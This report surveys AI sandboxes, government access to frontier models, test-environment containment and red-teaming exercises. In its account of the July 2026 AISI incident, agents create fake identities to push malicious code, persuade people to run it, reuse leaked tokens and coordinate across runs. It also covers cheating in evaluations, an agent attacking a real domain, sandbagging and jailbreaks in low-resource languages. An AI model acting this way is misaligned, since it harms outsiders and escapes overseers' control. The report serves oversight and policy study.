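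The results also call for caution because the company ran the tests, analysed them and wrote the report, although the regulator helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods. The company had hoped that the workshop would produce a checklist for clinicians to apply to the notes. It didn't, so the company wrote the questions later and, short of time, had a language model answer them. The company also reports one type of drift in 12% of simulated notes with both defences on, which can't be right if only 10% had any drift. The real-world test kept no patient data, so nobody can recheck a disputed note. Readers can find these problems because the MHRA published the numbers, whereas in Singapore only the firm and its tester would have had them.

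The tests measured fixes the company had already made and did not lead to new ones. Even with both defences on, one in five real notes contained something the judge considered risky. The company suggests extra safeguards or a limit on acceptable drift, but does not propose a figure. The MHRA's own recommendations include clearer guidance that manufacturers must keep a product within its intended purpose for as long as it is in use, not just when it enters the market.

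### More time, and a harder subject

The Department of Health and Social Care is paying £1.2 million a year for a third phase from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The plans include turning the earlier findings into guidance.

On 23 November 2026, the regulator opened a separate sandbox for mental health products, described in the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). Its partner is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service, and the research charity Wellcome funds the work. The announcement cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their wellbeing or mental health. The project will again face Numan's question of whether such a product counts as a medical device, this time with more at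 stake.

The new Airlock is still recruiting, so it has no results yet. Its testers will probably have to treat the user differently than TORTUS AI did. A clinician can catch a mistake in a draft note, but a distressed person talking to a chatbot has nobody to check the reply. That person may also push the conversation somewhere dangerous without meaning to attack the system, which makes adversarial testing harder to separate from ordinary testing.

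### The FCA's two programmes

The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms that are still experimenting with AI a controlled environment to try it out in. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page lists 19 firms in the 2026 group, from start-ups to the pensions company Scottish Widows. They got access on 13 July, presented their work at a showcase in late November and lose access at the end of December. The FCA states that taking part does not mean it has approved a firm's product.

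AI Live Testing is for firms that are further along in developing their AI. They need a proof of concept and a presence in UK financial markets, and must win a place through competitive selection, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA second cohort of AI live testing applications now open* (2026). FCA staff support them together with Advai, a company that specialises in automated AI testing. *Live Updates*, a regulatory monitoring page, describes three phases. The firm first describes the system and its risks, the parties then check the firm's framework for managing those risks, and finally they test the system.

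Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS are among the eight firms in the second group. Their applications include support for investors, explanations of credit scores, identity checks and the detection of money laundering (Jones, 2026, *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*). Identity checks and money-laundering detection need adversarial tests more obviously than a medical scribe does, because criminals have a strong motive to look for weaknesses in a bank's checks, while doctors have little reason to trick their own note-taking software. A few months of live use may include some of these attackers, but those who succeed are hard to count because they evade detection. The FCA's evaluation report will be much more useful if it separates failures under deliberate attack from failures with ordinary customers.

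The regulator has also promised a report on good and poor practice in financial AI. The report could reach many more firms than the live tests, particularly smaller ones without a bank's resources.

### American states relax the rules instead

A 2024 Utah law created the first AI sandbox in the United States. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a firm up to two years of "regulatory mitigation" while the firm runs a pilot. The firm may get an exemption from certain state rules, a cap on fines, or time to correct a violation before facing a penalty. It also gets feedback from experts, regulators and community members. Texas and Delaware have taken steps towards their own sandboxes.

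The main offer here is legal relief, whereas Singapore offers a tester but no relief. Relief lets a state observe a product that its rules would otherwise keep off the market, which can teach it things no laboratory test would. But an exemption doesn't find faults by itself, so someone still has to measure what happens during the pilot and compare it with what the suspended rule was meant to prevent. The relief also covers only the state's own law, so a waiver from Utah gives no protection under Californian or federal law.

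Temporarily relaxing rules does not necessarily weaken them permanently. Utah's programme focused on mental health for its first six months, and the legislature then passed a law regulating mental health chatbots.

### Do sandboxes work?

The best evidence so far concerns funding, and comes from financial technology firms in the FCA's original sandbox. The FCA chose firms that looked promising and might have raised more money anyway, so simply comparing firms inside the sandbox with firms outside it would be misleading. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the fact that firms entered at different times. It compares how funding changed at firms that had just entered with how it changed over the same period at firms that had not.

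After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 30%). They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. A second study, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found signs of benefits beyond the participating firms.

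These are good results for a policy meant to help start-ups. In VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, Cornelli and colleagues explain that such firms struggle to raise money because investors know less about a new product than its makers do and can't be sure how regulators will treat it. A place in the sandbox plausibly reduces both problems.

None of this measures safety. Investors care whether a product will make money and whether a regulator will stop it, but they have much less reason to care about harm to customers or strangers unless it leads to fines or lawsuits. A firm could learn nothing about its product's faults in the sandbox and still find it easier to raise money because the regulator had let it in. If investors treat entry as an endorsement, as the FCA warns them not to, the extra funding could help an unsafe product spread faster. The study also covers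 financial technology in general, including products with far more predictable faults than those of a language model.

The research agency Woodnewton independently evaluated the AI Airlock using interviews, observation and surveys. The MHRA reports that participants were very satisfied with how the programme was run. They also wanted it to produce clearer guidance, and technical experts thought that testing should last six to twelve months. People's opinions can help show whether a programme is well organised, but they can't show whether patients are safer.

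A study of safety could borrow the method of Cornelli and colleagues. Sandboxes still admit firms in batches, so researchers could run the same adversarial prompts on products that have just finished and on similar ones waiting to enter, then repeat the test a year later. With seven or eight firms in a batch, researchers would need several rounds to distinguish a real improvement from chance, and regulators would have to keep the prompts secret from the firms until then.

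## How governments get access to frontier models for testing

Firms apply to a sandbox to get something from the regulator, such as advice or relief from a rule. But the developer of a frontier model can usually launch it without help from a government testing institute, so the institute needs either the developer's goodwill or a law to get access to the model. The kind of access it gets limits what its tests can show.

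### What a failed attack can mean

Testers who have only the public interface can't tell why a model fails a task. If a new model fails to break into a dummy network, for example, the developer may have trained it to refuse, a filter outside the model may have blocked the request, the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have worded the task badly. Testers with only public access also have to wait for the release, by which time a dangerous model would already be in use.

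*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else a developer could provide. One option is a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also let testers switch the filters off. If the model still fails, a lack of skill becomes a more likely explanation. Testers still need the public version to judge the safeguards. Reducing safeguards also makes the test riskier. In July 2026, agents that the AI Security Institute was testing with reduced safeguards acted against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

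Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide the raw text from customers. If that text identifies the flaw in the network and includes a decision not to exploit it, the model refused or deliberately underperformed. The absence of such a passage is weaker evidence, because the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

The deepest access is to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour. Testers can then fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples. If a small amount of extra training makes it good at hacking, it probably had most of the skill already. Testers can also check its activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt, for signs that it is holding back. The developer can allow all this while keeping the weights on its own servers,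 by letting testers work through a controlled interface or inviting them to its offices.

Information about training helps testers decide where to look. A developer that removed hacking material from the training data may know roughly how much remains, and in which languages. Testers still need to test the model, since it may have learned to hack from other material. Officials who download an open-weight model can examine and modify the weights freely, but may know very little about how the developer trained it.

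### Missed dangers and false alarms

Charnock and colleagues call access "black-box" if testers can only send prompts and read the output, "grey-box" if they can see or change some of the internals, and "white-box" if they have full access to them. The authors combine these with information and time into three levels:

| | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might be suitable |
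|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Prompts before release, reasoning text, a helpful-only version, filters that testers can switch off | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, the safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Level 2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
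| Level 3 | Also full access to the internals and the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and full reports of the developer's tests | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Limited access makes testers miss dangers partly because they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. Even with the right prompt, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who try 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An attacker who makes more attempts might see it. Log-probabilities, which show the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, reduce this problem. Testers can use them to calculate the probability of a particular answer without having to generate it, though they still have to know which answer to check.

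Haste causes false alarms as much as limited access does. A model may solve a hard task once by luck, or the judge may mark a useless answer as a success, and testers without time for a second run will not find out. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another cause. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score overstates what the model can do. AISI therefore kept the two sets of tasks separate.

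Developers often allow much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. AISI's early plan for its own work shows what fits into a week. It had three tiers, with worrying results in one leading to the next:

- automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and the report
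- tests with some manual work, such as new attack strategies and limited expert red-teaming, which took one to two weeks
- full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people carry out a harmful task, which could take several weeks

A week of testing would cover the automated tests but leave little time to follow up on the results, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. If testing lasts a month, however, the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the results apply to a version that nobody will use.

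Developers can partly make up for short tests by sharing their own results. For example, OpenAI told METR, a research group that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the developer's full test reports, outside testers could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

Developers have reasons to refuse testers deeper access. Testers who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. A leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers, and testers who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces can deal with most of this, and that Level 2 is "clearly within reach". They are probably right about the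 individual pieces, since developers have already provided several of them. But when the paper was written, no outside tester had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for Level 3 relies on experiments with open models. The paper also doesn't measure how many dangers testers have missed for lack of access, which would be hard to do without giving someone better access and comparing the results.

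### Britain asks

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but voluntary agreements have given it substantial access. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes much more than an ordinary customer could see for their work on safeguards that year. The law firm Burges Salmon lists models, documentation, non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that the institutes received several versions of the companies' filters and information about known weaknesses.

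The UK and US AI Safety Institutes also agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them, according to the UK institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. This made sense for Britain because most of the companies it wanted to test were American. It also meant that the UK institute depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

### Washington invites

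President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished it by the August deadline. The tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release, and companies can decline them. The White House had still not released the framework in September, so outsiders couldn't tell what access companies would give testers, how long testers would have, or what would happen if a model proved highly capable of cyberattacks.

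A second voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", followed in the autumn. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

American developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with their own government, which can do far more to them than the UK's AISI can. In June 2026, US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). After that, a developer may treat an invitation to voluntary testing from the US government as close to an order.

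### Brussels can insist

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, its AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

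The Commission can request access to a model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fine. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, as long as they have no ties to any AI provider. This condition could be hard to meet because many of the best testers have worked for a developer or been paid by one.

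Article 92 does not mention helpful-only versions, reasoning text or weights. It leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing acts, so the power's practical value depends heavily on those acts. If "access" turned out to mean only the public interface, testers could not tell which of the four explanations for a failed attack was correct.

The article gives the Commission a power to investigate, but providers do not have to wait for its evaluation before launching a model. The main basis for testing before release is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. It calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues believe the Code's minimum corresponds to their Level 1,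 which includes a helpful-only version and reasoning text, but a developer could interpret "appropriate" more narrowly.

### Seventeen days in autumn

On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had for the first time been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The likely reason, Politico reported two weeks later, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them.

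The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The security argument has some logic. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with early access is another place from which it could leak. But British systems run much of the same software, and AISI's testers could have helped find the flaws sooner.

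Washington reversed the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 it started earlier, since Anthropic was already withholding that model on 9 September. The reversal only allowed companies to share their models, and AISI still has to ask each one.

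### Should testing be compulsory?

The British government's position on legislation shifted during 2026. In March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought that AISI needed no further legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, as Hersey (2026) reported. By July, Narayan was telling Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

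The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a law, and its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, or any action when the government's testers and the company disagree about a model's safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants to go further, with a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

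In early December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also called for independent tests of models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She compared the tests with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The case for testing open-weight models before release is particularly strong because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so regulating quickly after something goes wrong would not help much. But their developers are also the hardest to reach, as many of them are in China and someone else can put the files online.

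The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea the next day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued a British law could do little to slow an industry concentrated in the United States and China, and might cut Britain off from the technology it needs to defend itself. British organisations mostly rent AI from foreign companies through subscriptions and cloud services, so if a developer stayed out of Britain, its absence would affect many industries at once.

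The strength of this argument depends on what the law would require. A duty to give AISI a month with each model might delay a British launch, unless AISI tested while the developer ran its own checks. Few companies would abandon a rich market over that. A duty to obtain AISI's approval would be a much greater risk for developers and harder to justify scientifically. In its early account of its methods, AISI considered the field too young to certify any system as safe. There are no agreed standards for frontier models like those that inspectors apply to aircraft wings.

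If developers keep launching their best models in the EU despite the Commission's new powers, Reynolds's warning that they would stay away will look weaker. That would be only partial evidence, because the EU is a much larger market and does not make developers wait for an official test.

A British law might not have helped in September either. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, so a law requiring testing before a model went on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. To reach such a model, Parliament would have to claim a right to test products not sold in the country. A US company might then have to choose between obeying British law and following a request from the White House, and it would probably follow the White House.

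Forcing companies to give access could make some tests worse. Developers have given AISI unpublished tools and details of their safeguards because they get free expert help in return. A company that hands over a model under legal threat might provide only what the law lists. A law could avoid this by setting a minimum and leaving room for deeper voluntary work. But somebody would have to define the minimum, and Charnock and colleagues' three levels are among the few attempts to do so.

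AISI would also need enough staff to use its new rights. Metreweli compared its annual funding of £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, or about £1 for every £25,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on privileged access and put more effort into research and Britain's private testing industry. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another intervention by the US government, though private testers also need access to the models.

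For now, the government prefers an international agreement. It plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said it could include technical standards and independent verification. Common rules would address much of Reynolds's objection, because a developer could no longer avoid testing by skipping one country. The rules would need the support of the United States, which has so far kept its own tests voluntary.

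## How the isolated test environment is built and what happens when it fails

An institute that has obtained a frontier model still needs somewhere to run it. Containing a chatbot is fairly easy because a dangerous answer stays on the testers' screens, but an agent can act on its answers. To test whether an agent can break into a company's network, testers have to give the agent a network and the means to attack it, and make sure the agent attacks nothing else.

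### The parts of a test environment

AISI runs its cyber tests in "ranges", which are simulated networks. Testers hide a piece of data, called a flag, in the range, and the agent's task is to retrieve it. A flag makes scoring simple, since the agent either gets it or doesn't. The written task must be solvable and make clear where the agent may go, and testers can get either wrong.

The agent's tools let it run code and issue commands, usually on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the physical computer that runs it. A capable agent might break out, so in March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can.

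Testers surround the virtual machine with the services a real company would have, such as file servers and staff accounts. Irregular, a private company that tests frontier models, describes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* how its engineers invented a name for a simulated company and later discovered that it matched a real internet domain. The agent's instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs the agent kept to them. In a few runs, it used the environment's internet access to try to get into the real domain instead.

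Network limits determine which addresses an agent can reach. Its credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what it can open there. A key that opens only a dummy mail server is harmless, but it would be dangerous if it also opened the institute's own cloud account. Logs record the agent's commands and connections so testers can reconstruct what it did. A stop control ends the run, cuts the connections and cancels the credentials.

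Information can also leak into the environment. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such clues could help a model recognise that it is being tested, and they would be useful to an agent that escaped.

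### Should the agent have the internet?

An agent without internet access can't look things up or download better tools when it gets stuck, as a human hacker can. It may therefore fail a test whose real-world equivalent it would pass, which may lead officials to underestimate the model. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular still considered internet access necessary for a full test of cyber capabilities, even after its own mishap.

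Connecting test environments to the internet goes against long practice in computer security. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) explains that technology firms have isolated these environments for a generation so that the malware and other software they examine can't cause collateral damage. Specialists began to debate connecting them just after models from at least three firms had got online and breached real victims.

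As a compromise between full isolation and open internet access, testers can copy the tools an agent is likely to need into the environment, or allow connections to a short list of websites. Both approaches require testers to guess what the agent will need. A list of approved sites also offers less protection than it seems to, because many sites that host useful software also let visitors post messages and contact other users.

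Internet access can spoil the measurement too. If an agent finds a published solution or gets help from someone outside, the score no longer reflects its own skill. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The incident that led AISI to change its methods began four days later.

### The incident of July 2026

The AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. The developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools for the task. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

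| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also contacted other people directly and tried to persuade them to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment.

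The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The incident took up time for the maintainer, who had to deal with a fake contribution and its fake supporters, and for GitHub, which hosts the project and had to help remove what the agent had left behind. The institute also admits that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on alert humans.

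Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about one run in five, but that rate is weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because agents in separate virtual machines could still affect one another through the internet. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

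The agents used the connection the testers had given them. None tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's own systems, so none of this was an escape in the technical sense.

### Why it happened, and why nobody noticed

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. They include the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit instructions about what agents must not do online. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) did not need such instructions.

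In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

A clearer prompt might not have prevented the attack. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

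The agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, but no alarm went off until the morning of 28 July. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself, so the alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving its systems. The institute then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded that detection after the fact "will not be enough", as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

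The institute had allowed open internet access because it judged this acceptable with earlier, weaker models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most evaluation activity. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes, with support from the NCSC.

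The institute removed internet access and blocked it at two layers, so a single wrong setting should no longer let an agent out. Agents can still use tools they would otherwise have downloaded, because the institute now provides resources locally. It watches tests live and runs automatic checks before each one. Granting internet access in future will need a specific justification.

The network block is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it works whatever the agent is trying to do. A live monitor, typically another frontier model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, has to recognise a harmful action. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. According to the broadcaster WDEZ, Anthropic has built a narrower monitor that looks for attempts to probe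 or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These events are easier to define than "harmful behaviour", so detecting them requires less interpretation.

Cutting off internet access has a drawback, but it affects only some results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December on the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger security than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so internet access could hardly have improved their results. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and a failure like this is harder to interpret if an agent can't fetch the tools that a human attacker would use.

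AISI describes the October changes as a first phase, and they cover "most" evaluation activity, not all of it. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour and to have METR carry out an independent review. Meanwhile, the agents are becoming harder to contain. In late September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

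### Australia's advice to testers

Australia also had reason to worry about tests, because an OpenAI incident had affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. The prime minister's department (PM&C) then produced the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November 2026. The recommendations ask officials to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents but create no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

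Two days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for any organisation, inside or outside government, that tests AI for cyber capabilities or for use in its own cyber defence. It focuses on tests where agents can run code or use networks and credentials, or where testers have weakened a model's safeguards.

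The ASD and AISI agree on the main point. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. The ASD also recommends that testers:

- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke
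- rehearse an emergency shutdown
- use the lessons of past incidents to improve later tests

The first item would have helped AISI most. If someone had asked in July what an agent could do with open internet access, there is a good chance they would have thought of fake accounts. Rehearsing a shutdown would have helped less, because AISI stopped its runs quickly once it knew about the problem. Short-lived credentials protect the keys that testers hand out, but they would probably not have covered the token GPT-5.6 Sol picked up, which another agent had left online.

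The ASD addresses its guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise tests. This makes sense given AISI's experience, because the engineers who set up a range may not be the right people to decide how much risk the public should bear. If someone senior has to approve internet access for each new model, an outdated judgement is less likely to go unnoticed. The guidance doesn't cover agents in live operation, so a bank testing an agent on real customers in a regulator's sandbox would need other advice.

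### Who can afford a safe test

AISI spent about two months on the first phase of its repairs, with several teams, help from the NCSC and a much larger budget than most testers have. It expects secure testing to burden smaller evaluators most. A university group or a young testing company has many of the same fixed costs, such as local copies of tools, a second network barrier and someone to respond to alerts at night, but has far fewer tests to spread them over.

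Free software covers part of the cost. AISI gives away its toolkit for isolating agents, and in June 2026 it released parts of the research software behind its evaluations. A small evaluator still has to pay people to configure the software correctly and keep it up to date. If it can't afford to, it may have to leave the riskiest tests to governments and developers, or run them on a developer's own systems, where the company under test also controls the logs.

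## How people write adversarial prompts in government exercises

Testers run a model or application where it can do no harm, then enter prompts meant to make it fail. Software increasingly writes these prompts, often by altering ones that people wrote first. Governments still bring people together to write prompts by hand, because a linguist in Hanoi or a security researcher in Virginia may think of a failure that the test's designers did not.

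### From a list of harms to a checked entry

Singapore's IMDA has published an unusually detailed account of how to run such an exercise. In November 2024 it invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to look for harmful stereotypes in four language models. It worked with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public tests of AI.

According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the organisers began by choosing the harms to test for. They listed nine kinds of bias with the help of an American benchmark, then asked the participants in two online workshops for examples from their own countries. Each national group voted for the three kinds that mattered most to it. The Indian group added caste to the list, and the South Korean group added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed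 out that age prejudice in their country tends to be against the young rather than the old.

Few of the experts had worked with AI, so they spent a day learning to write prompts and judge replies. Each country sent five red-teamers and one annotator to check their entries, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). IMDA asked the red-teamers to write as ordinary users would and not to attack the models, because it wanted to know how bias appears in daily use. This is a very loose use of the term "red-teaming", but it makes the results more relevant to ordinary users.

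The test took four hours, half in English and half focused on the participants' other languages. The testing website hid the models' names so that a model's reputation would not influence anyone. When red-teamers thought a model had failed, they flagged the conversation and wrote down why. They earned three points if they had needed one prompt, two points for two prompts and one for three. IMDA wanted to turn the entries into a benchmark, and single prompts are easier to reuse on other models. Teams earned bonus points for covering more kinds of bias and for original approaches.

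The annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged conversations, or 60%. IMDA found this review the hardest part of the project. Annotators had to know the language and the culture, had too little time, and could choose only between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one borderline case, a model advised a man from the Indian state of Bihar to look for a partner in Bihar's cities. A red-teamer flagged the answer as narrow-minded, but many Indians look for a partner from their own region. The share of accepted conversations varied greatly between countries, and some of that variation probably comes from the annotators rather than the models.

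The points also influenced what people wrote. According to the University of Tokyo, participants found that making the model choose from a short list of biased answers worked best. IMDA later listed such prompts as a limitation of the exercise, because a model that has to pick one of two groups may simply pick the one listed first. Repeating the prompt with the order reversed would settle whether it had, but red-teamers competing for points have little reason to do this.

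### Two days in Arlington

In the autumn of 2024, NIST piloted ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that tests applications with people as well as with fixed lists of prompts. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join the online red-teaming round and that 457 people enrolled.

In its pilot, NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and its report reproduces the instructions (NIST, 2025). Red-teamers tried to make a television guide give away endings, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel planner invent places. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort they took and whether the red-teamers had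 changed their strategy.

Using stand-ins for dangerous material let NIST invite the public without showing anyone the real thing. But developers train models hard not to explain how to make a weapon, and may have done nothing to stop them from revealing the ending of a television series. A red-teamer who gets a model to reveal the ending has therefore learned little about whether it would explain how to make a weapon.

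The organisers then chose participants for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. It took place in October alongside a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers took part over two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Their targets were Meta's open model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, a Synthesia tool that generates video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence.

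The participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when participants asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The number alone doesn't show how serious the problem was, because outsiders can't tell how often each method worked, how many were variations on one idea, or whether the companies have since blocked them.

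One invitee, a humanities PhD, described the event in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*. Plain language was often enough to get around the safeguards, and the author thought it was a real shift that developers now had to worry about people with a humanities background.

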